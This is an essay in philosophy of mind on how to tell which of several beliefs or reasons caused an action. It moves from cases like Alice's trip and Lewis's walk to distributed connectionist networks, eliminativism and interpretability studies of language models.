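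This doesn't follow just from the fact that Amelie didn't go to meet Steve. Seeing Steve might have been her reserve reason, as sending e-mail was Alice's. Intervening on her reason to meet Carol would show that that reason caused her trip only if we also stopped the reserve reason from causing the trip instead.

We can write this out for Alice. Let a be 1 if she decides partly on the basis of her belief about her assistant, and 0 if she doesn't. Let m be the same for her belief about e-mail. She goes if either a or m is 1. In the preemption case she considers her e-mails only if she doesn't think of her assistant, so

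m = 1 − a.

In fact a = 1 and m = 0. If we remove her belief about her assistant, a becomes 0, m becomes 1, and she goes anyway. But if we remove that belief and hold m at 0, she stays at home. If her trip had been overdetermined, a and m would both have been 1, and she would still have gone if we had removed her belief about her assistant and held m at 1.

A drug that stopped new considerations from coming to mind would have the right effect, even if we didn't know beforehand whether Alice was thinking about her e-mails. No such drug exists, so this test explains what the difference between preemption and overdetermination is but doesn't give us a practical way to detect it. The test also requires functional discreteness, because we have to be able to remove one belief without disturbing the other.

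An intervention can show that a belief caused something without showing that it guided an action. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, quotes Davidson's later example of a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger and knows that loosening his grip would do it. This thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. He would have held on without the belief, but he didn't let go intentionally. Causal theorists therefore say that the belief and desire must cause the action "in the right way". Speaks asks whether this leaves "because" as unexplained as Davidson's opponents had left it.

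### What the action was for

Davidson thought nobody had a good alternative to causation for saying which reason someone acted on. Capraru agrees that reasons cause actions but thinks several philosophers have since found one. Carl Ginet appeals to the intention that accompanies an action. If Amelie intends to meet Carol by going to Chicago, Ginet thinks she is going for that reason, whether or not the intention causes the trip. George Wilson and Scott Sehon appeal to the purpose of the trip and think we can't explain what a purpose is in terms of causes.

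On Wilson's view, someone acts intentionally if and only if they are acting in order to do something. *Wilson’s teleological alternative to causalism* suggests that Davidson would probably have seen this as the beginning of a causal theory, since he would have explained "in order to" by saying that beliefs and desires cause the action in the right way. But according to Capraru, Wilson also hints that reasons may cause actions. Wilson mainly objects to the idea that causation is part of what we mean when we explain an action by a reason.

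Sehon's *Free Will and Action Explanation* gives three ways to judge what an action was directed at. We should ask whether the action was an appropriate way to achieve the goal, given the agent's circumstances and beliefs; whether the goal was of value to the agent; and what the agent would have done in different circumstances. Alice valued both goals, and going to the office was an appropriate way to achieve either, so we have to ask what she would have done if, for example, she had needed to go to the library to see her assistant. Sehon and a causal theorist can therefore use much of the same evidence, but they disagree about whether it is evidence of a cause.

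Purposes are less help when we want to know which belief guided someone. The woman at the bus stop was trying to get to work on time, whichever belief led her there. Whether Clouseau relied on the hotel or the train, he was trying to find out if the butler was lying. Sehon could ask what the woman would have done if the strike had included buses. We would learn from the answer which belief she used, but nothing new about her purpose, since her goal would be the same either way.

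Appealing to imagined circumstances has problems too. Löhrer (2006), in *Abweichende Kausalketten, abwegige Handlungsverläufe und die Rückkehr teleologischer Handlungserklärungen*, concludes that causal theorists and teleologists have reached a stalemate. Causal theorists can't say in causal terms what is wrong with cases like the climber's, and teleologists have trouble with claims about what would have happened in other situations.

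Capraru tries to break the stalemate by asking why people so often do what they have reason to do. This is easy to explain if reasons cause actions, but looks like an enormous coincidence if they don't. Wilson answers a similar question by saying it is a fundamental fact about agents that they won't try to do something unless they think it might serve one of their goals. Capraru's argument gives a good reason to think that reasons cause actions in general, but it is weaker evidence that causation is what makes one of Amelie's two reasons the reason she acted on. Capraru distinguishes these claims and offers the argument mainly for the first.

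### Perhaps there is no further fact

Frances Egan describes another view, which she associates with Daniel Dennett, on which we attribute beliefs and desires to people to describe patterns in what they do, much as we describe a family's spending by giving a monthly average. On this view, beliefs and desires are not inner causes of behaviour. Looking inside Alice for the belief that made her go to the office may be as mistaken as looking for the average somewhere in the family's house.

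Dennett's *Two Contrasts* (1991) replies to Ramsey and colleagues by comparing everyday psychology to a craft. People are very good at predicting what others will do, but their theory of how they do it is "the ideology about the craft", which may be false. Someone who agrees could say that we use the craft to predict that Alice will go to her office, and that the assumption that one or both of her belief-desire pairs must have caused the trip is only ideology.

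On this view, there can still be an answer. If Alice would have followed her assistant to the library without thinking about her e-mails, that is part of the pattern in her behaviour, and it supports saying that she went to see him. There is no answer only when everything she did, and would have done, fits both explanations equally well.

Suppose that two women both know about the strike and the repairs, that both take the bus, and that they would act, speak and remember alike in every situation we could imagine. As far as I can see, a causal theorist can still say without contradiction that the belief about the strike led one of them to take the bus and the belief about the repairs led the other. But Ramsey and colleagues say that, according to common sense, which belief led to the action is an empirical question, and I find it hard to see how evidence about the women's behaviour could answer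 it. The causal theorist would need evidence about their brains and a way to tell which brain events correspond to which belief.

People often care about the answer. A judge might be more lenient with someone who poisoned Charles out of mercy than with someone who wanted him out of the way. That gives us a reason to look for more detailed evidence, such as whether the poisoner had turned down a painless treatment that would have kept Charles alive. But the fact that people care doesn't show that there must be an answer in every case.

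### The walk from Nassau Street

Lewis's walk from the street to the railroad resembles a case of this kind, because he would leave the street at right angles on either picture of Princeton. But his two compass beliefs are not related in the way Alice's two reasons are. He can't use the belief that Nassau Street runs east-west to work out where the railroad is unless he also believes that they are parallel, and if he believes that, he doesn't need to know which way either of them runs.

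The simple test gives the right answer about the belief that they are parallel. Without that belief, Lewis would have taken a different route, because no other belief of his would have led him to walk off at right angles. We can therefore say that he walked as he did because he believed they were parallel, even if we don't know which fragment he was using, since both contain that belief.

On Hoek's question-based account, Lewis wasn't using either picture as a whole, so neither compass belief guided him. A theorist who thinks whole fragments become active would say one of the pictures was available to him as he walked, but its compass belief might still have had no effect.

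We could try to find out by turning the walk into a conflict case. Suppose Lewis comes to a sign saying that the railroad is half a mile to the south. If he is using the east-west picture and thinks he is walking south, he will carry on. If he is using the north-south picture, he will think he is walking east or west, and the sign will puzzle him. But he didn't need compass directions for the walk, and reading one on the sign may bring one of the pictures to mind. So his reaction would show how he read the sign, but only suggest what he was thinking before he saw it.

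Watching for surprise without mentioning directions would be better. Someone who thinks he is walking south at midday expects the sun in front of him, and someone who thinks he is walking east expects it on his right. But the street and the railroad really run northeast-southwest, so the sun would be about 45 degrees from where either belief led him to expect it.

### Two copies of one belief

If we describe fragments as sets of possible worlds, the belief that the street and the railroad are parallel belongs to both of Lewis's fragments only in the sense that it is true in every world of each set, so there are no separate copies to tell apart. But on Bendaña and Mandelbaum's theory, Lewis may have one copy in the fragment he uses on the street and another in the fragment he uses on the train, and he can use or change one without the other. We can then ask which copy guided his walk.

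We can explain the walk without knowing which copy of the belief guided it, because both copies have the same content and, together with the same desire, lead to the same route. Similarly, if a traveller has two prints of the same map, we can explain why she turned left by saying what the map shows, whichever print she was holding.

Which copy Lewis uses starts to matter when only one of them changes. Suppose another passenger on the train convinces him that the street and the railroad meet at right angles. If he revises only the fragment he is using, as Bendaña and Mandelbaum think people normally do, the copy in his street fragment stays the same. The next time he wants to walk from Nassau Street to the railroad, he will follow the street to the crossing if he uses the corrected fragment, but will set off at right angles to the street, as before, if he uses the street fragment.

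Even if he does set off at right angles, we can't be sure which copy guided his earlier walks. He may have relied on the copy in his train fragment until he changed it, and only then switched to the other. But since his conversation on the train, the two fragments have contained conflicting beliefs about how the street and the railroad lie, so the route he takes now is evidence of which belief he is using.

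## Can the question be answered for a system that does not store its beliefs separately?

When we ask which belief led Alice to her office, we assume that her beliefs are functionally discrete, so that one can cause an action while another plays no part in it. This assumption is easy to check in some artificial systems and much harder to check in others.

Lewis mentions a computer, described by the logician Nuel Belnap, that answers questions from a data bank that may contain contradictions. Its designers have to stop an inconsistency in one place from spoiling the answers everywhere else. Belnap declined to suggest that people and the computer might solve this problem in similar ways, but Lewis thought that any body of information that handles its own inconsistencies, including a data bank, does so by being fragmented, because of something about how the information is stored or used.

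Suppose the data bank contains both "Nassau Street runs east-west" and "Nassau Street runs north-south", and the computer prints "east-west". In an ordinary computer, each entry has an address in memory, so an engineer can find out which addresses the program read before it answered. Ramsey and colleagues point out that one sentence may be stored at scattered addresses, and that someone looking at a list of everything in memory might struggle to find it. But an engineer who understood the system could still erase that sentence without changing the others.

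Even when two entries would each have led to the same answer, the engineer may be able to tell from the record of what the program read that it used only one of them. But a program can read an entry without using it, so the engineer would also have to check what the program did with the entry afterwards.

### A network that learned about dogs, cats and fish

Ramsey and colleagues built a small connectionist network, Network A, that stores information differently. It judges whether sixteen sentences about animals are true, of which ten are true and six are false. The network receives each sentence as a string of sixteen digits, eight for the animal and eight for what the sentence says about it. The table gives four of these sentences, followed by one used only for a second network.

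| Sentence | Digits for the animal | Digits for the rest | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | 1 (true) |
| Cats have fur | 11001100 | 00001111 | 1 (true) |
| Cats have fins | 11001100 | 00001100 | 0 (false) |
| Fish have fins | 11110000 | 00001100 | 1 (true) |
| Fish have eggs | 11110000 | 11001000 | 1 (true) |

The digits set the activity of sixteen input units, which send signals to four hidden units, which in turn send signals to one output unit. Each connection has a strength, called its weight. A hidden unit multiplies each input by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, and adds a further number of its own, called its bias. It then converts the total into a level of activity, and the output unit does the same with the signals from the hidden units. If xᵢ is the activity of input unit i, the activity of hidden unit j and the final output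 y are

hⱼ = f(Σᵢ wᵢⱼxᵢ + bⱼ)  and  y = f(Σⱼ vⱼhⱼ + c),

where w and v are weights, b and c are biases, and f is the function that does the converting, such as the logistic function. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the network has 68 weights and 5 biases. Everything it has learned is in those 73 numbers.

Nobody decides which weights and biases will hold which sentence. Ramsey and colleagues trained the network by back propagation, a standard method that compares the network's output with the correct one and then adjusts every weight and bias slightly to reduce the error. They stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one.

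The trained network could also classify some sentences that weren't in its training data as true or false. That data included the information that dogs and cats both have fur, paws and fleas, and that dogs have legs. When Ramsey and colleagues tested it on two new sentences, it classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

If a child had worked out that cats have legs, we might ask whether she relied on what she knew about dogs' legs, cats' paws, or both. Ramsey and colleagues think it makes no sense to ask this about Network A. Each weight helps to encode many sentences, and each sentence depends on many weights, so no separate part of the network stores the information that dogs have legs.

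An input unit set to 0 contributes nothing to the total, so only the weights from units set to 1 affect an answer. "Cats have fur" sets eight input units to 1. "Cats have fins" sets six of those eight to 1, and no others. Every weight and bias that helps the network reject "Cats have fins" therefore also affects how it responds to "Cats have fur".

Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B on the same sixteen sentences as Network A, plus "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, we could point to the node for the new sentence and ask whether it played a part in a particular answer. But they found many small differences spread throughout the weights and biases of Networks A and B, and could not identify any of them as the belief that fish have eggs.

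"Fish have eggs" is an awkward example for them, though. The ninth and tenth input units are set to 1 only for this sentence, so the weights from those units don't affect the other sixteen answers. Changing just the four weights from the ninth unit could make the hidden units respond to "Fish have eggs" as they do to the false sentence "Fish have legs". Network B would then reject the new sentence, and its other sixteen answers would be unchanged.

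This is an accident of the code, and no other sentence in the set has an input unit to itself. The change would also affect answers to sentences the network was never trained on, such as "Cats have eggs", so it wouldn't remove just one proposition. Still, this case is a reason to examine each network before concluding that nothing in it can be added or removed separately.

### From the network to the claim that there are no beliefs

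According to Ramsey and colleagues, in the common-sense view, beliefs have content, are functionally discrete, and help cause other beliefs and actions. Ramsey and colleagues call these claims propositional modularity. They argue that if human memory works like Network A, nothing in it has all three features, so people have no beliefs in the common-sense sense. This conclusion is known as eliminativism.

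A theory can be badly wrong about something that exists. Astronomers before Copernicus misunderstood how the planets move, but nobody concludes that the planets they studied were unreal. Chemists did conclude that phlogiston, the substance that burning things were once supposed to give off, did not exist, because nothing in the new chemistry was enough like it. Ramsey and colleagues admit that there is no precise test for telling these two kinds of case apart. They think that if our memories were like Network A, beliefs would turn out not to exist, as phlogiston did.

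They defend only this conditional claim, and only for networks that meet three conditions. The information must be spread widely over the weights, the hidden units must not stand for particular things or features, and the network must be a rival to other psychological theories. A network that only described how the brain carries out a more familiar kind of reasoning would not count against the existence of beliefs.

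Their second argument concerns what believers have in common. We ordinarily group together everyone who believes that dogs have fur and generalise about them. Networks A and B both store the information that dogs have fur, and so would countless others trained on slightly different lists. But Ramsey and colleagues say that these networks share no feature, describable in terms of weights and units, that we could use to generalise about them in this way.

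Critics have suggested two places to look for a discrete belief. One is the pattern of activity in the hidden units when the network receives a sentence. For "Dogs have fur", Network A's four hidden units have activities of 21, 75, 73 and 12 (apparently out of 100), and each sentence produces its own pattern. Ramsey and colleagues reply that the pattern disappears as soon as the network processes something else, whereas most of us have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even while thinking about other things.

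The other suggestion is that the belief is the network's lasting disposition to produce that pattern. This would allow the network to have many beliefs at once. But the dispositions all depend on the same weights, and Ramsey and colleagues see no way to say that one of them took part in an inference while another did not. Listing what Clouseau would do if asked about the hotel or the train doesn't show whether he used his belief about the hotel or his belief about the train to infer that the butler is lying.

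The speed at which people learn new facts is a reason to doubt that their memories are like Network A. If we tell Henry that his car keys are in the refrigerator, he can remember it immediately, but a network of this sort needs extensive retraining to learn one new sentence. Ramsey and colleagues don't have to answer this objection, since they claim only what would follow if such networks were good models of human memory.

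Stich, who had helped make this argument, soon came to doubt its last step. In *Do True Believers Exist?* (1991), he points out that even if common sense says many false things about beliefs, it doesn't follow that there are no beliefs. Whether it follows depends on how words refer. If "belief" refers only to states that fit nearly everything common sense says about them, a few errors would be enough to show that beliefs don't exist, but by the same rule most of what science describes wouldn't exist either. If it refers instead to whatever people have been talking about all along, however badly they described it, we could almost never show that something doesn't exist. Stich came to think that no correct theory of reference settles cases like this, so eliminativism may be neither true nor false.

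This does not solve the original problem. If Alice's memory were like Network A, we might continue to say that she has beliefs, but nothing in her memory would show which of them led her to the office.

### Separate effects from shared connections

The most direct reply is that pieces of information can have separate effects even when they are stored in the same connections. In *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, Forster and Saidel (1994) take the argument of Ramsey and colleagues to rest on the idea that if the connections encoding one representation are active, everything else encoded in them must be active too. They offer a counterexample, which Frances Egan describes as a very simple network in which a single representation can come or go even though it is spread over the network.

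A simpler, invented example shows how something like this is possible. Suppose a network has two inputs and one output, which it computes by multiplying each input by its own weight and adding the results. We want it to output 2 for the cue (1, 1) and 6 for the cue (1, −1). The table shows weights that would store each item alone, and the result of adding those weights together.

| What the network stores | First weight | Second weight | Response to (1, 1) | Response to (1, −1) |
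|---|---|---|---|---|
| First item only | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Second item only | 3 | −3 | 0 | 6 |
| Both items | 4 | −2 | 2 | 6 |

In the last row, both weights reflect both items, and both carry a signal whichever cue the network receives. Yet the second item does not affect the network's response to the first cue. We could change the second item, or delete it by subtracting 3 from one weight and −3 from the other, and the response to (1, 1) would still be 2. So the first item produced this response, and the second had no part in it.

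A defender of the original argument could answer that the two items are stored separately, the first in the sum of the two weights, which is 2, and the second in the difference between them, which is 6. The items would then only look mixed together when we examine one weight at a time. This may be right, but it doesn't help the eliminativist much. Ramsey and colleagues concede that a hidden system of discrete storage would seriously undermine their argument, though they think their critics should have to show that one is likely.

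Haybron (2000), in *The causal and explanatory role of information stored in connectionist networks*, defends explaining what a network does by citing only some of the information stored in it. He argues that any problem with such explanations arises because the items are superposed (the same connections store several of them), not because each item is distributed over many connections. Ordinary computers are evidence for this, since they can scatter one sentence over many addresses without making it any harder to erase.

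Even superposition is a problem only to the extent that the cues overlap. If the invented network receives the cue (1, 0), its response is 4, of which 1 comes from the first item and 3 from the second. We can calculate these shares because the network only multiplies and adds. Network A's sentences overlap heavily, and its hidden units don't simply add up their inputs, so we usually can't divide its answers this way. Its answer about cats' legs is probably closest to a mixture, in which everything relevant affects the outcome.

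### Beliefs at a higher level of description

Andy Clark thinks eliminativists have been looking for beliefs at the wrong level. In *Beyond Eliminativism*, he argues that a good higher-level description can group mechanisms that are physically quite different, and that talk of beliefs may do this even if it doesn't pick out separate states inside each system. Economists do something similar when they count both a banknote and an entry in a bank's records as money.

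This is a good reply to the argument about what believers have in common. Networks A and B may share no interesting pattern of weights, but both accept that dogs have fur, and that may be all we need to group them together. It is a weaker reply to the question about Clouseau. Even if we can learn from a higher-level description that he believes two things, we need something more to determine which of them he used.

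According to Stich, Clark proposed that we can find out whether a belief guided an action by asking whether the agent would have acted the same way without it. We can ask this without looking for separate parts in the person's memory.

Stich replies that the test fails for Clouseau, who might have remembered the closed hotel if he hadn't thought of the train. He is right, and the test failed for Alice for the same reason. But the objection assumes that Clouseau could have recalled one belief before the other affected him. Network A computes each answer in a single pass from input to output, with no stage at which one stored sentence is retrieved first and makes another unnecessary. The test may therefore not be at fault for failing to identify such a sentence.

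We could still apply a version of Clark's test to the network by retraining it without "Dogs have legs" and checking whether it still accepted "Cats have legs". If it didn't, we would have some evidence that its original answer had depended on learning that dogs have legs. But retraining could change all 73 numbers, and a network that started from different weights might generalise differently. We would also learn more about how training had shaped the network than about what was at work in it when it answered.

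In a later book, *Associative Engines*, Clark went further and rejected the idea that common sense must treat beliefs and desires as straightforward causes. He followed Dennett in holding that a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict what it does by treating it as rational, but he added that it must be able to judge that it has misapplied a concept and must sometimes have conscious experiences involving that concept. Reviewing the book in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, Stich (1994) doubts that his cat could make such a judgment, though his family would insist that the cat has beliefs. His more serious complaint is that philosophers, including himself, had been making claims about what ordinary people think without testing them. Psychologists have been surprised by how people expect objects to move, and he sees no reason why people's assumptions about beliefs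 should be easier to guess.

### Whether common sense says anything about the brain

Frances Egan agrees with Ramsey and colleagues that common sense treats beliefs as causes, but she thinks they are wrong to infer that a representation can't have any effect if it has no part of the network to itself. Researchers who work on distributed representations generally assume that these representations have effects, and Ramsey and colleagues give no argument against this.

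Egan argues that beliefs could still be causes even if connectionist theory found no role for them. A state can be a discrete cause in one science without corresponding to anything significant in the science below it. Her example is the gene for sickle cell anaemia, which a geneticist can treat as a single cause although the chemical structure that realises it may have no special importance to a biochemist. The example is odd because biochemists had long since traced the disease to one altered amino acid in haemoglobin. But her general point doesn't depend on it, since an economist can say that a rise in interest rates caused a recession without expecting interest rates to appear in physics.

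Egan calls her view minimalism. On this view, beliefs as common sense understands them are inner states with content that cause actions and other beliefs in certain typical ways. For example, someone who wants something and believes that doing A is the only way to get it will normally do A. This common-sense understanding includes nothing about how the brain realises these states. By the age of six or seven, children can competently explain what people do by their beliefs and desires, and Egan says there is no evidence that they have any opinion about whether each belief has a separate place in the head.

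She holds that two systems could behave alike although only one had beliefs, so her view isn't behaviourism. She imagines a robot that acts like a person because Martian scientists are working its limbs by remote control. The scientists' beliefs cause the robot's movements, so we would be wrong to explain those movements by attributing beliefs to the robot. Discovering that most people were robots of this kind would refute common sense, but discovering that their memories were distributed networks would not.

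In *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, Bogdan argues that the eliminativist faces a problem on either reading of propositional modularity. On the weaker reading, something in the head realises our beliefs. Common sense may well accept this, but a connectionist network could be that something. On the stronger reading, the machinery of the mind is itself divided into parts that correspond to individual beliefs. Connectionism might refute this, but nobody has shown that common sense claims it.

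He supports this by describing how loosely we ascribe beliefs. We can say that David believes the sand is hot whether David is an English-speaking adult, a small child or a chimpanzee. David needn't put the belief into words, or think about heat as we do. We also switch freely between saying that a woman sees a boat approaching and saying that she sees that a boat is approaching, though nobody supposes she has separate kinds of vision for objects and facts. If our descriptions don't correspond to differences in how minds work, we shouldn't expect to learn from them how someone's memory is built.

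Bogdan also suggests that common sense succeeds partly because it doesn't depend on any particular design. This is plausible, because people were predicting each other's behaviour long before anyone knew about neurons.

These replies make it easier to defend the claim that people have beliefs than the claim that someone acted on a particular one. When we say that Alice went to see her assistant and not to send e-mail, we seem to be describing what happened in her as well as her general habits. Bogdan allows that when we ascribe causal roles to beliefs, we may not mean to trace actual causal paths in the mind. If so, the claim about Alice can't describe such a path, and we would have to base it on a pattern in what she does and would do, as Dennett suggests. Egan still holds that the belief was a cause, but she accepts that the structures realising it might be arbitrary from the point of view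 of lower-level science. We might then be right that a particular belief caused Alice to go, yet have no hope of confirming it by examining her brain.

### Language models

The language models behind today's chatbots also store what they have learned in shared weights, but have billions of them. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers proposes that we try to explain such systems by identifying their attitudes, such as belief and desire, towards propositions. He challenges researchers to develop "thought logging", which would record a system's relevant attitudes over time. If the record listed only what a model believed at each moment, we would still have to find out which beliefs led to a given output.

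In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose four standards that a representation inside a model should meet, to some degree, before we treat it as something like a belief. It should be reasonably accurate, cohere with the model's other representations, work the same way across subjects, and be used by the model.

The last standard matters because researchers can often read information out of a model that has no effect on what the model does. Suppose we added a fifth hidden unit to Network A that became active whenever a sentence was about dogs, but gave its connection to the output a weight of 0. Researchers could tell from this unit whether a sentence was about dogs, but switching it on or off would never change an answer.

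Researchers test whether a system uses a representation by altering it and seeing whether the output changes. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked the model Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". They then replaced internal activity that seemed to represent Texas with activity representing California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model was using its representation of the state to work out the capital.

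They also found signs of a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. The original answer may therefore have had two sources that led to the same answer, like the woman's two reasons for taking the bus, and the substitution doesn't show how much each contributed. The substitution changed a passing pattern of activity, the kind of state that Ramsey and colleagues said was too short-lived to be a belief. It did not change the stored information that Austin is the capital of Texas.

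We could distinguish the possible sources of an answer better in a case where they conflict. Suppose we tell a model that the capital of Texas has moved to Houston, and then ask it for the capital. If it answers "Houston", we can infer that it relied on what we told it. We might still be able to read "Austin" from its internal activity, but we would have to alter that activity to find out whether it was making the model more likely to answer "Austin" or had no effect.
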